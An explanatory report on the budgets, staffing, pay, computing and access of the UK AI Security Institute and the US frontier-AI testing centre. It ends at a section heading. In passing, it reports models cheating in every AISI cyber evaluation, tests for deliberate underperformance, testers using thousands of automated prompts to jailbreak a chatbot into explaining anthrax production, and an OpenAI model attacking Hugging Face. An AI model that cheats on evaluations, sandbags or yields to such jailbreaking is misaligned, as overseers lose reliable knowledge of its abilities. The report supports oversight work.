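# Staff, computing and time: how much frontier AI testing governments can do

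## What government model testers do and what limits them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when it is released. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and, with added software, carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since 2023, governments have had their own teams test these models, often in the weeks before release. The teams look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

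Two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, do most government testing of frontier AI models. Both are much smaller than the companies whose models they test, and those companies release new models every few months. Can the testers keep up, and how much depth and credibility do their findings lose when they have to rush or test only in part?

### Where the two bodies came from

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot released in late 2022, surprised British ministers. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the foreword to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government wanted to test the models itself mainly for practical reasons. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard, and nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge about weapons and national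 security, which only governments have.

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes another, older worry, which academics call the Collingridge dilemma. While a government waits to learn what a new technology does, the technology spreads and becomes harder to control. Britain, the United States and Singapore all set up national bodies in 2023 in the hope of learning sooner.

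The UK's AI testing institute had four names in under two years. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

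The American body was founded in autumn 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that same autumn, on 30 October. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on the first day of his second term, but the testing body continued. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

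### One test, from agreement to report

Testers need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and they first have to choose which models to ask for. The AI Safety Institute (2024) said early on that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. It would pick those most likely to have harmful abilities, judging partly by how much computing went into training them and partly by how easily people could get hold of them. The US centre works through signed agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre signed its first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need no permission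 for open-weight models, which anyone can download, but they usually get them when everyone else does.

Next comes access, and its quality matters a great deal. The public version of a model refuses many harmful requests, and from a refusal a tester learns nothing about what the model could do for someone who got round it. In October 2024 the UK institute set out what it wanted from developers in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*:

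- a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no training to refuse;
- the power to switch the safeguards on and off, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests;
- the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it a little further;
- regular conversations with the company's own staff who know the model best.

It also wanted developers to guarantee that they would not log its tests, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. Deeper access covers the model's internals, meaning its full private reasoning or the activity inside the network as it works. Testers who want to know why a model did something, and not only what it did, need this access most. In practice, testers get some of these things. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST said only that developers "frequently"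 supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The testers then settle which risks to examine. The UK institute's list, in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, covers several areas:

- cyber-attacks;
- chemistry and biology;
- the strength of safeguards;
- autonomy, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or do AI research unaided;
- loss of control, which takes in behaviour such as deliberately underperforming in a test;
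- effects on society, such as persuasion.

The US centre has a narrower remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". For each area, specialists have to work out the steps by which a model's skill could lead to real harm, which takes rare expertise and often highly sensitive information. They also have to test more than one part of a field. The UK institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind is little guide to how it would do on the others.

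Building the tasks takes most of the specialists' time. The simplest are question sets. The UK institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. A language model marks the answers against an expert's marking guide, and human experts check that its marks agree with theirs. Other tasks require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a whole simulated network. One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Tasks also go out of date. Models outscored the human experts on the biology questions in 2024, and a test that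 every strong model passes can no longer distinguish between them.

Because time is short once a model arrives, the UK institute does as much as it can beforehand. Staff write down the methods, the comparisons and the form of the results, draft the report, and have it reviewed. They leave only the final prompts and settings until they have the model.

Those settings are part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers reword the instructions, give the model tools, let it try again, train it on similar tasks or break its safeguards. Software added around the model can also make a large difference. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, the best such software in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal set-up. Good elicitation needs skilled engineers, and they have to do most of it during the limited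 testing period. Scores can also be too high if engineers tune the set-up on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets apart. In 2024 it said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the limit of a model's ability, and in late 2025 it still acknowledged that it might be underestimating what models can do.

Computing costs begin when testers start running the attempts. Models perform differently from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat each task, usually ten times in the 2025 results. They also cap the number of tokens, fragments of text often shorter than a word, that a model may read and write in one attempt. A low cap can make a capable model look weak. In one experiment, the AI Security Institute raised the cap to 50 million tokens, far above the usual setting, and models succeeded at substantially more hacking tasks.

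The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute gave the model ten attempts at an attack task called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each, or as many as a billion tokens for one model on one task. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Its results kept improving with more tokens right up to the cap, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher success rate.

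After the runs, staff read the transcripts, which record each step the model took, because a score can understate or overstate what a model can do. Mythos Preview failed a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its skill with industrial systems remained unknown. A model can also pass by cheating. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Transcripts of long tasks take a long time to read, so the institute has released software, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help its staff and others find the passages that a person still has to judge.

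The last step is the report, and by now the scarce thing is time. The testing window is the number of days or weeks for which testers have a model before its release or before their report is due. A developer that hands over a model on the 1st of the month and releases it on the 15th has given them two weeks. In its *Early lessons*, the institute sorted its tests into three tiers by how long they take:

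| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many risk areas | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack methods, some probing by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full probing by experts, sometimes trials with human volunteers | Several weeks |

The tiers were an ideal that testing did not necessarily follow each time, and the institute meant to move up a tier only when the one below turned up something worrying. Even so, the two-week window in the example has room for the light tier and perhaps some of the standard one, but not the elevated tier. Missing that tier matters because its trials with volunteers are the most direct way to learn whether a model helps someone do harm. In one such study, people without scientific training who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds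 of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In 2024, the institute was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model to work around the short window. How similar the earlier model must be is an unsolved scientific question.

Developers and officials see more of the results than the public does. From the start, the UK institute planned to publish only some of its results and to keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game them. It has good reasons for this, but outsiders have to take much of its work on trust.

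### What the testers cannot do

Neither body can block a release. The UK institute is not a regulator, does not label any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to launch. In the United States, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency, not the US centre, responsible for deciding which models count. Under its terms, the scheme cannot be interpreted as a mandatory licence or a requirement for clearance before release.

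Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a model by other means. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, and that Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order rested on export licensing and that Anthropic already had a testing partnership with the US centre. The centre is also part of the Commerce Department but cannot use this power itself.

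For ordinary releases, testing depends on what developers agree to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Outsiders can't easily judge how large these gaps are because the White House finished its framework for the scheme in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

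## The UK AI Security Institute: money, staff and pay

The UK AI Security Institute is the larger and richer of the two testing bodies. Its website lists its money, computers and access to models under a heading about having the resources "to move fast". If it struggles to keep up with the developers, smaller bodies will struggle more. The published figures for its resources are hard to reconcile.

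### Totals and yearly budgets

Since 2023, ministers, departments and newspapers have given figures for the institute's funding that range from £66 million to £360 million. Some are budgets for one year, others are totals for several years, and two were given without a time period.

In 2023 the government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the institute, with an initial lump sum of £100 million.

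The clearest yearly figure for the institute's funding is £66 million, for April 2025 to March 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent department, set aside this amount in its table of planned research spending. It is about 0.5% of the £13.9 billion in the table, and a little over a third of the amount planned for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. The institute's website gives the same figure "per financial year". The department's accounts don't show whether actual spending matched the plan. DSIT (2026) divides the department's £15.5 billion of spending that year among a dozen main areas, and the institute is not one of them.

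Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for the institute in June 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK spending review*. DSIT's annual report places that money in a research settlement covering the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly, it comes to £60 million a year, which is £6 million less than the institute's 2025–26 budget, before accounting for inflation.

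The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) put the government's backing at £360 million without giving a period. This is most likely the total from the institute's founding in 2023 to the end of the settlement in 2030. Reading it as a yearly budget would overstate that budget more than fivefold. Subtracting the £240 million for the later years leaves £120 million for the first three, of which £66 million belongs to 2025–26. The remaining £54 million is plausible for the two start-up years, when the institute was still hiring its first researchers. On this reading, the £100 million of 2023 overlapped with later budgets. If it had been additional to them, the total would be £406 million.

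The chancellor, John Healey, then added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced on 24 October. The announcement doesn't specify how many years this money covers, although it promises £10 million "per year" for work on how AI will change jobs. Spread over the four years of the existing settlement, the extra money would raise the institute's average annual budget from £60 million to £90 million, roughly a third more than in 2025–26. Spread over only the last three of those years, it would raise the average to £100 million, roughly 50% more than in 2025–26.

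The £240 million and the new £120 million also add up to £360 million, but this is a coincidence, because The New York Times published its figure about five months before Healey's announcement.

| Sum | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 2023 | Initial total for the taskforce |
| £66 million | 2025 | One year, 2025–26 |
| £240 million | June 2025 | Total for four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
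| £360 million | May 2026 | Total with no stated period, probably 2023 to 2030 |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Additional total with no stated period |

### How many people, and who counts

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived to chair the taskforce in June 2023, the whole department employed one AI researcher. Eleven months later, Hogarth reported more than 30 technical researchers in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By the time DSIT published its accounts in July 2026, the institute had more than 100 technical staff. That October, the AI minister also referred to "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Because "over 100" is only a minimum, outsiders can't tell from it whether the institute grew during 2026.

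The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all, but the institute's website gives "100+" for technical staff alone and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, without numbers. The newspaper appears to have applied the technical count to the whole organisation, in which case the true total is higher.

The technical count is the more useful one for judging how much testing the institute can do, but even that overstates the number of people free to test a new model. The institute's website names seven research areas, which include alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended) and society's resilience to AI as well as the risks it tests for. An even split would put about 14 technical staff on each. Some technical staff build and maintain the institute's testing software, and others work on long research projects that aren't tied to any particular release. The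 institute had tested more than 30 models by the time of the 2025–26 accounts, or roughly one a month since it took its present form in November 2023.

A small team can still do a lot when software handles the repetitive work. The New York Times described four of the institute's experts trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. The institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Testing for dangerous abilities depends more on specialists and is harder to automate, so a shortage of biologists or security experts will affect it first.

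### Recruiting against the developers

The institute competes for staff with the companies whose models it tests. Its founders tried to make up for this by running it like a young technology company. Hogarth called it a "startup inside the government" and argued that the state could keep pace only if it worked fast and improved its products as it went. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, to recruit there as well as in London. In the 2024 report, Hogarth mentioned "difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" without giving details.

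The recruits come mainly from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Davies, who was 25 in May 2026, came from Harvard and chose not to take the usual route to a technology job in San Francisco.

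Staff at the institute outside the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times. That is a high salary in British public service, but the newspaper also reports that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even $2 million, the least such a package could be, is about ten times the institute's maximum. Not everyone at the institute would get such an offer, but the experienced engineers and researchers who are best at drawing out a model's full ability would.

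A bigger budget would not close this gap by itself. If all 100 technical staff earned the full £145,000, their salaries would come to £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The institute could therefore afford to pay its technical staff more, but not to match the developers. A hundred packages of $2 million would cost about £150 million a year, more than twice the current budget and well above the £100 million it might reach with the new money. The institute could instead pay a small number of specialists much more, if the government were willing to let some officials earn several times as much as their colleagues.

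So far, the institute has relied on motives other than money. Some staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", a spell of public service before or between other jobs. They see models before the public does, and they advise people with power. In May 2026, for example, Leung was also advising the prime minister on AI. However, someone who mainly wants to learn how frontier models work will learn more at a developer. The institute's website promises "privileged access" to how the companies develop their models, but The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created.

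In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, credited the institute with drawing top technical people into government despite lower pay. They called those people its most critical asset and warned against overstretching them. They thought the institute should leave tasks such as funding research to others, although it already has more than £15 million to give out in grants.

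How long people stay is much less clear, because the institute's website gives a headcount but no leaving rate. The senior technical team was fairly stable until mid-2026. Leung, Irving and Summerfield held leading posts in both 2024 and 2026, while Yarin Gal, a research director in 2024, no longer appeared among the leaders on the website. Three leaders staying is only weak evidence about the engineers below them, who have the most to gain from moving. Staff on a tour of duty are also expected to leave, and people who leave take with them their skill at getting the most out of a particular kind of model. Inspect, the institute's testing software, reduces the loss. It is free for anyone to use, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, so new staff may already know how to use it.

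Hiring from the industry also brings conflicts of interest. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times was reporting that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive" but right. Had he kept the stake, the chair of a body that tests Anthropic's models would have had a large financial interest in their success.

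Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to remove, because their owner can sell them. Other ties are harder to deal with. Someone on a temporary posting at the institute may expect to apply next to the company whose model they are testing, and may prefer not to embarrass it. But a rule against hiring people with ties to developers would exclude most of those who have built a frontier model, and the tests would be worse. The institute has accepted these ties to get skilled staff. Outsiders cannot easily check for bias, because the institute keeps much of its work confidential.

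The government has also created new employers for the same specialists. The October 2026 package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weak points in the country's critical computer systems, and £60 million for a wider cyber-defence programme. All three will need people who understand AI and either biology or computer security. DSIT had already raised its estimate of the risk of a skills shortage from "possible" to "likely" during 2025–26. That rating covered digital skills across government, and the department said it was still recruiting the people it needed.

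### Public supercomputers

The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing across two programmes. This is the largest figure on its website, but it is not a budget. One programme is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for British researchers. The other aims to build an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. In 2024 Hogarth described a £1.5 billion investment in AI computing as support for both government and academia, so the institute shares these machines with universities. The website doesn't give the number of hours the institute gets on them, which a tester would need to know.

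Computing capacity is growing. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. The government has committed £1 billion to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger, and has promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than its capital budget in 2025–26, which the department attributed to "the supercomputer project". For 2026–27, DSIT planned to raise the budget of the unit that pays for the expansion by £150.3 million, a sum that also covers investment in British AI companies.

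More public computing will help the institute run open-weight models, train them further and study how they change. It will also help with experiments on ways to make AI systems safer. It will hardly help with testing unreleased models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and testers send it requests remotely. The cost of a long test then depends on what the developer charges or how much free use it allows, so a supercomputer in Bristol cannot reduce it.

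Under the plans for the AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits, which are prepaid use of their models. That is twice the public money going into the lab, which shows how large this kind of cost can be. The Treasury's announcement mentions no such credits for the institute. Credits would be a quick way to pay for longer tests, but the institute would then rely on a gift from the companies it examines.

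### A new department and new directors

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and soon abolished DSIT. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, along with the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which in AI is "equivalent to three generations" of frontier models. He asked for a promise that the institute would keep up its momentum.

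Ruth Anderson replied for the government that AI now had a dedicated minister who attends cabinet, and that the institute would sit in the prime minister's department. In the answer Computer Weekly reported, she did not say how long the move would take.

Tarassenko's warning is plausible, although 12 months was an estimate and testing can continue during a reorganisation. The harm would come from delays to hiring approvals, contracts and budgets as they pass from one set of officials to another while developers keep releasing models. The visible evidence is mixed. The institute received its extra £120 million within about three months of the move, but at the end of November the footer of its web pages still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished.

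The institute also changed directors in the same period. Beaumont was still interim director in mid-2026. By 30 November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell shared the title, and the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) went out in both their names. An institute that changes its directors and its parent body within months has to spend some of its leaders' time on internal reorganisation.

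The institute's access to models has been less secure than its budget. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. Some of the testing windows described earlier last 17 days or less. More staff or better pay would not have helped, because the institute has no legal power to demand a model.

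By October the argument had widened to whether the institute was the right kind of body at all. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), published in the political magazine *The House*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Taylor granted that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but saw it as treading a "delicate path". Developers have given it access to their models partly because it advises and does not punish. Legal powers would secure that access, but might make companies less willing to share anything the law did not require. Without such powers, a request from a foreign government can end the access.

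Narayan had set out the government's position on 12 October, in the speech praising the institute's experts. The minister compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without enforcers. Four inspectors covered thousands of mills. Narayan argued that a country needs expert institutions, such as the institute, as well as laws. The institute would also take a significant role in shaping technical standards, and the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

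The institute needs the developer's consent, whereas the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without its owner's. Part of the work on standards will fall on the same hundred or so technical staff, and the October money will reduce their workload only if the institute can hire more people at the pay it offers.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The lack of statutory powers for access to models came second, after the need to define harms and acceptable risks. The committee scrutinises the business department, but the institute now belongs to the prime minister's department.

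## The US testing centre: its budget and its list of tasks

The US centre does the same kind of testing as the UK institute on about an eighth of the money. It also has many other duties, such as writing technical standards and tracking Chinese AI, and the same small staff has to do all of this work.

### Three years at $10 million

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the law for that year allowed "up to" $10 million.

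The Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to update their computer systems, also lent the centre $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026. That added about $5 million a year, so IFP puts the centre's annual working budget at about $15 million. The loan covered the period up to September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress's temporary funding package would keep the fund going, but that does not give the centre a new loan. Unless the centre has found other money, it began fiscal 2027 with about a third less than the year before.

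The White House has requested $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027. About $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would be new. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, splits the new money into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. NIST would add 34 posts, but the same request would cut the agency's total funding by 54%, mostly by dropping one-off projects that Congress had added. AI is the only field in which NIST asks for an increase.

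Congress has not yet settled the centre's budget for fiscal 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May in a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). Budget slides from NIST (2026) show that the bill would give its laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the White House wanted and 14% less than in fiscal 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion but has no figure for the centre. The government is running on temporary funding that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such funding normally continues at the previous year's rate, which is $10 million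 for the centre.

### Seventeen tasks

Most of the centre's work comes from the AI Action Plan, a strategy the White House published in July 2025. NIST counts seventeen tasks for the centre in the plan (Smith, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Even with the loan, the centre had less than $0.9 million a year for each task. The plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them.

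IFP sorted the tasks, along with others the commerce secretary had announced a month earlier, into four groups. It then estimated what each group would cost at an "equipped" centre, meaning one with enough money to do everything.

| Group | Main tasks | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hire leading researchers; run hackathons; work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding and controlling AI | $3.5 million |
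| Tests and standards | Build tests for weapons-related and cyber abilities, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack; write standards for secure data centres and responding to incidents | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring and testing | Test American and foreign models; track the use of AI abroad; help set up a centre where companies share warnings of AI-enabled attacks | $13.7 million |
| Findings and industry | Brief other agencies; represent the country in international standards bodies; help companies protect their AI from theft | $10.2 million |
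| Everything else | Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

The total is $84 million a year. IFP also priced a "limited" centre at $26 million. It would run basic tests and write baseline standards, but would drop the hackathons and the work with DARPA and have little capacity to deal with industry or foreign partners. The White House's request for $27 million is close to IFP's minimum. NIST prepared that request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a release that IFP cites as a reason to spend more.

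### Where the $84 million comes from

IFP estimated the cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year. It took a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. It added 10% to the staff bill for further overheads, then set contracts and grants at 10% of that total and computing at 8%.

These percentages determine the computing budget. If the base is B, then B + 0.10B + 0.08B = $84 million, so B is about $71.2 million. Computing, at 8% of B, comes to about $5.7 million, and contracts and grants to about $7.1 million. Dividing the staff part of B by the cost of a post gives about 184 people. The same steps turn any other budget into an approximate number of posts:

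| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Posts it could pay for | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $27 million | White House request, fiscal 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 184 | $5.7 million |

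The centre's headcount is not public. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts and $56 million for all of the agency's AI work, but does not list the centre separately. At about $600,000 a post, $10 million would pay for about 17 people. A staff of 17 to 33 would fit the centre's careers page, where NIST describes the teams as "small". Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies could raise the number.

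IFP's cost per post looks sound, because NIST's own figure is almost the same. NIST asked for $16.053 million to add 34 posts, and by IFP's ratios that sum would pay for 35. IFP admits that using a single salary for all staff overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. The extra 10% for overheads may also count some costs twice, since the 1.8 ratio already covers much of NIST's running costs.

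The computing estimate is much weaker. IFP ties it to the staff bill, but the cost depends on the number of models, attempts and tokens. A limited centre would still have to run the core tests on each important new model, yet the formula gives it $1.8 million for computing, against $5.7 million for the equipped centre. Even the larger sum would pay for only about 16 posts. The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview showed that a cap on tokens can hide part of a model's ability. The computing bill would be lower if developers gave the centre free use of their models, but IFP's formula doesn't include this.

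IFP also assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the engineers who build them could move on to running them. The UK institute's biology questions suggest that tests become outdated sooner, since models overtook the human experts on them within about a year of the institute's founding. Replacing tests that often would remove the later savings, because the builders would have to start again and somebody else would have to run the tests. The $84 million total would not change, since it already includes a full year of building tests.

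Some tests remain useful after the best models have passed them because they can still measure weaker models. This helps the centre track Chinese models, such as Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it assessed in 2026. Standards and methods for analysing results also last longer than question sets. IFP's assumption is reasonable for this work but poor for tests of the newest American models before release.

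With $84 million, an equipped US centre would have slightly less money than the UK institute, whose budget for 2025–26 is £66 million (about $89 million). To show how small $84 million is, IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the work as Britain does. This is a weak argument, because a model costs the same to test whichever government does it.

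### Pay and hiring

A larger budget helps only if the centre can fill its posts. In December 2025 NIST invited software engineers, AI researchers and specialists in cyber security and biology to apply. It described the centre as "a startup within government".

Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the 2025 pay limits at $195,200 on the ordinary scale and $250,600 for a small number of executives, most of whom need Senate approval. The institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, puts the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. Bonuses can raise an ordinary employee's pay up to the executive limit. To pay more, the centre would need the government's personnel office to grant a special exemption called "critical position pay". According to IFP, NIST can also use separate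 scales for senior scientists that go above the ordinary limit.

The ordinary American salary cap is almost identical to the UK institute's cap of £145,000, under which the institute has built up a technical staff of more than 100. The cap probably does more harm in the United States, where most of the leading developers recruit. But it can't be the main reason the centre is so small, because until now the centre has had money for only a few dozen people at any salary.

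Other rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The centre requires US citizenship, which rules out the many foreign researchers in American AI, and its employees must work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Ethics rules can force recruits to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which may be worth far more than their salary. Ordinary federal hiring is also slow because managers must rank applicants by fixed criteria. Until 2028, agencies can use direct-hire authority to skip most of those steps for technical AI jobs, which speeds up the choice between applicants but does not attract them.

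Secondments partly get round the pay cap. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and the lending organisation can share the cost. The act doesn't cover companies, which employ most of the people who know how to get the best performance from a frontier model. The Pentagon has a separate scheme for exchanging staff with companies, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs across the government.

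A newer way to recruit is the US Tech Force, which places technical staff in agencies for one or two years. It drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But agencies pay the salaries themselves, so a centre with $10 million could take on very few recruits.

### Who wants a bigger centre

The centre has supporters in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is $7 million less than the White House requested. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

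Obernolte thinks the sum in the bill is too low. In committee, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it on the grounds that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. At a hearing on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the software company Hugging Face, Obernolte again put the need "closer to $100 million a year". That is near IFP's $84 million, but FedScoop's report gives no calculation for Obernolte's figure.

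Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at the hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", but he did not endorse a figure. He wanted to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", a phrase that staff at the UK institute also use. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reported that she was expected to lead the committee after the November elections. Her leadership would help the bill, though other committees control the money.

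Twenty-six companies, universities and campaign groups, including IFP and led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the House's budget leaders on 21 April to ask for more money for NIST and the centre. They didn't name an amount. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

IFP suggests that NIST move money from its other laboratories if Congress doesn't act. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million this way would take nearly 9% of the laboratories' fiscal 2026 funding, and the White House already wants to cut their budgets. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could accept money from industry and philanthropists to pay for fellowships and partnerships. Some of the donors could be companies whose models the centre tests.

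### The case for a small centre

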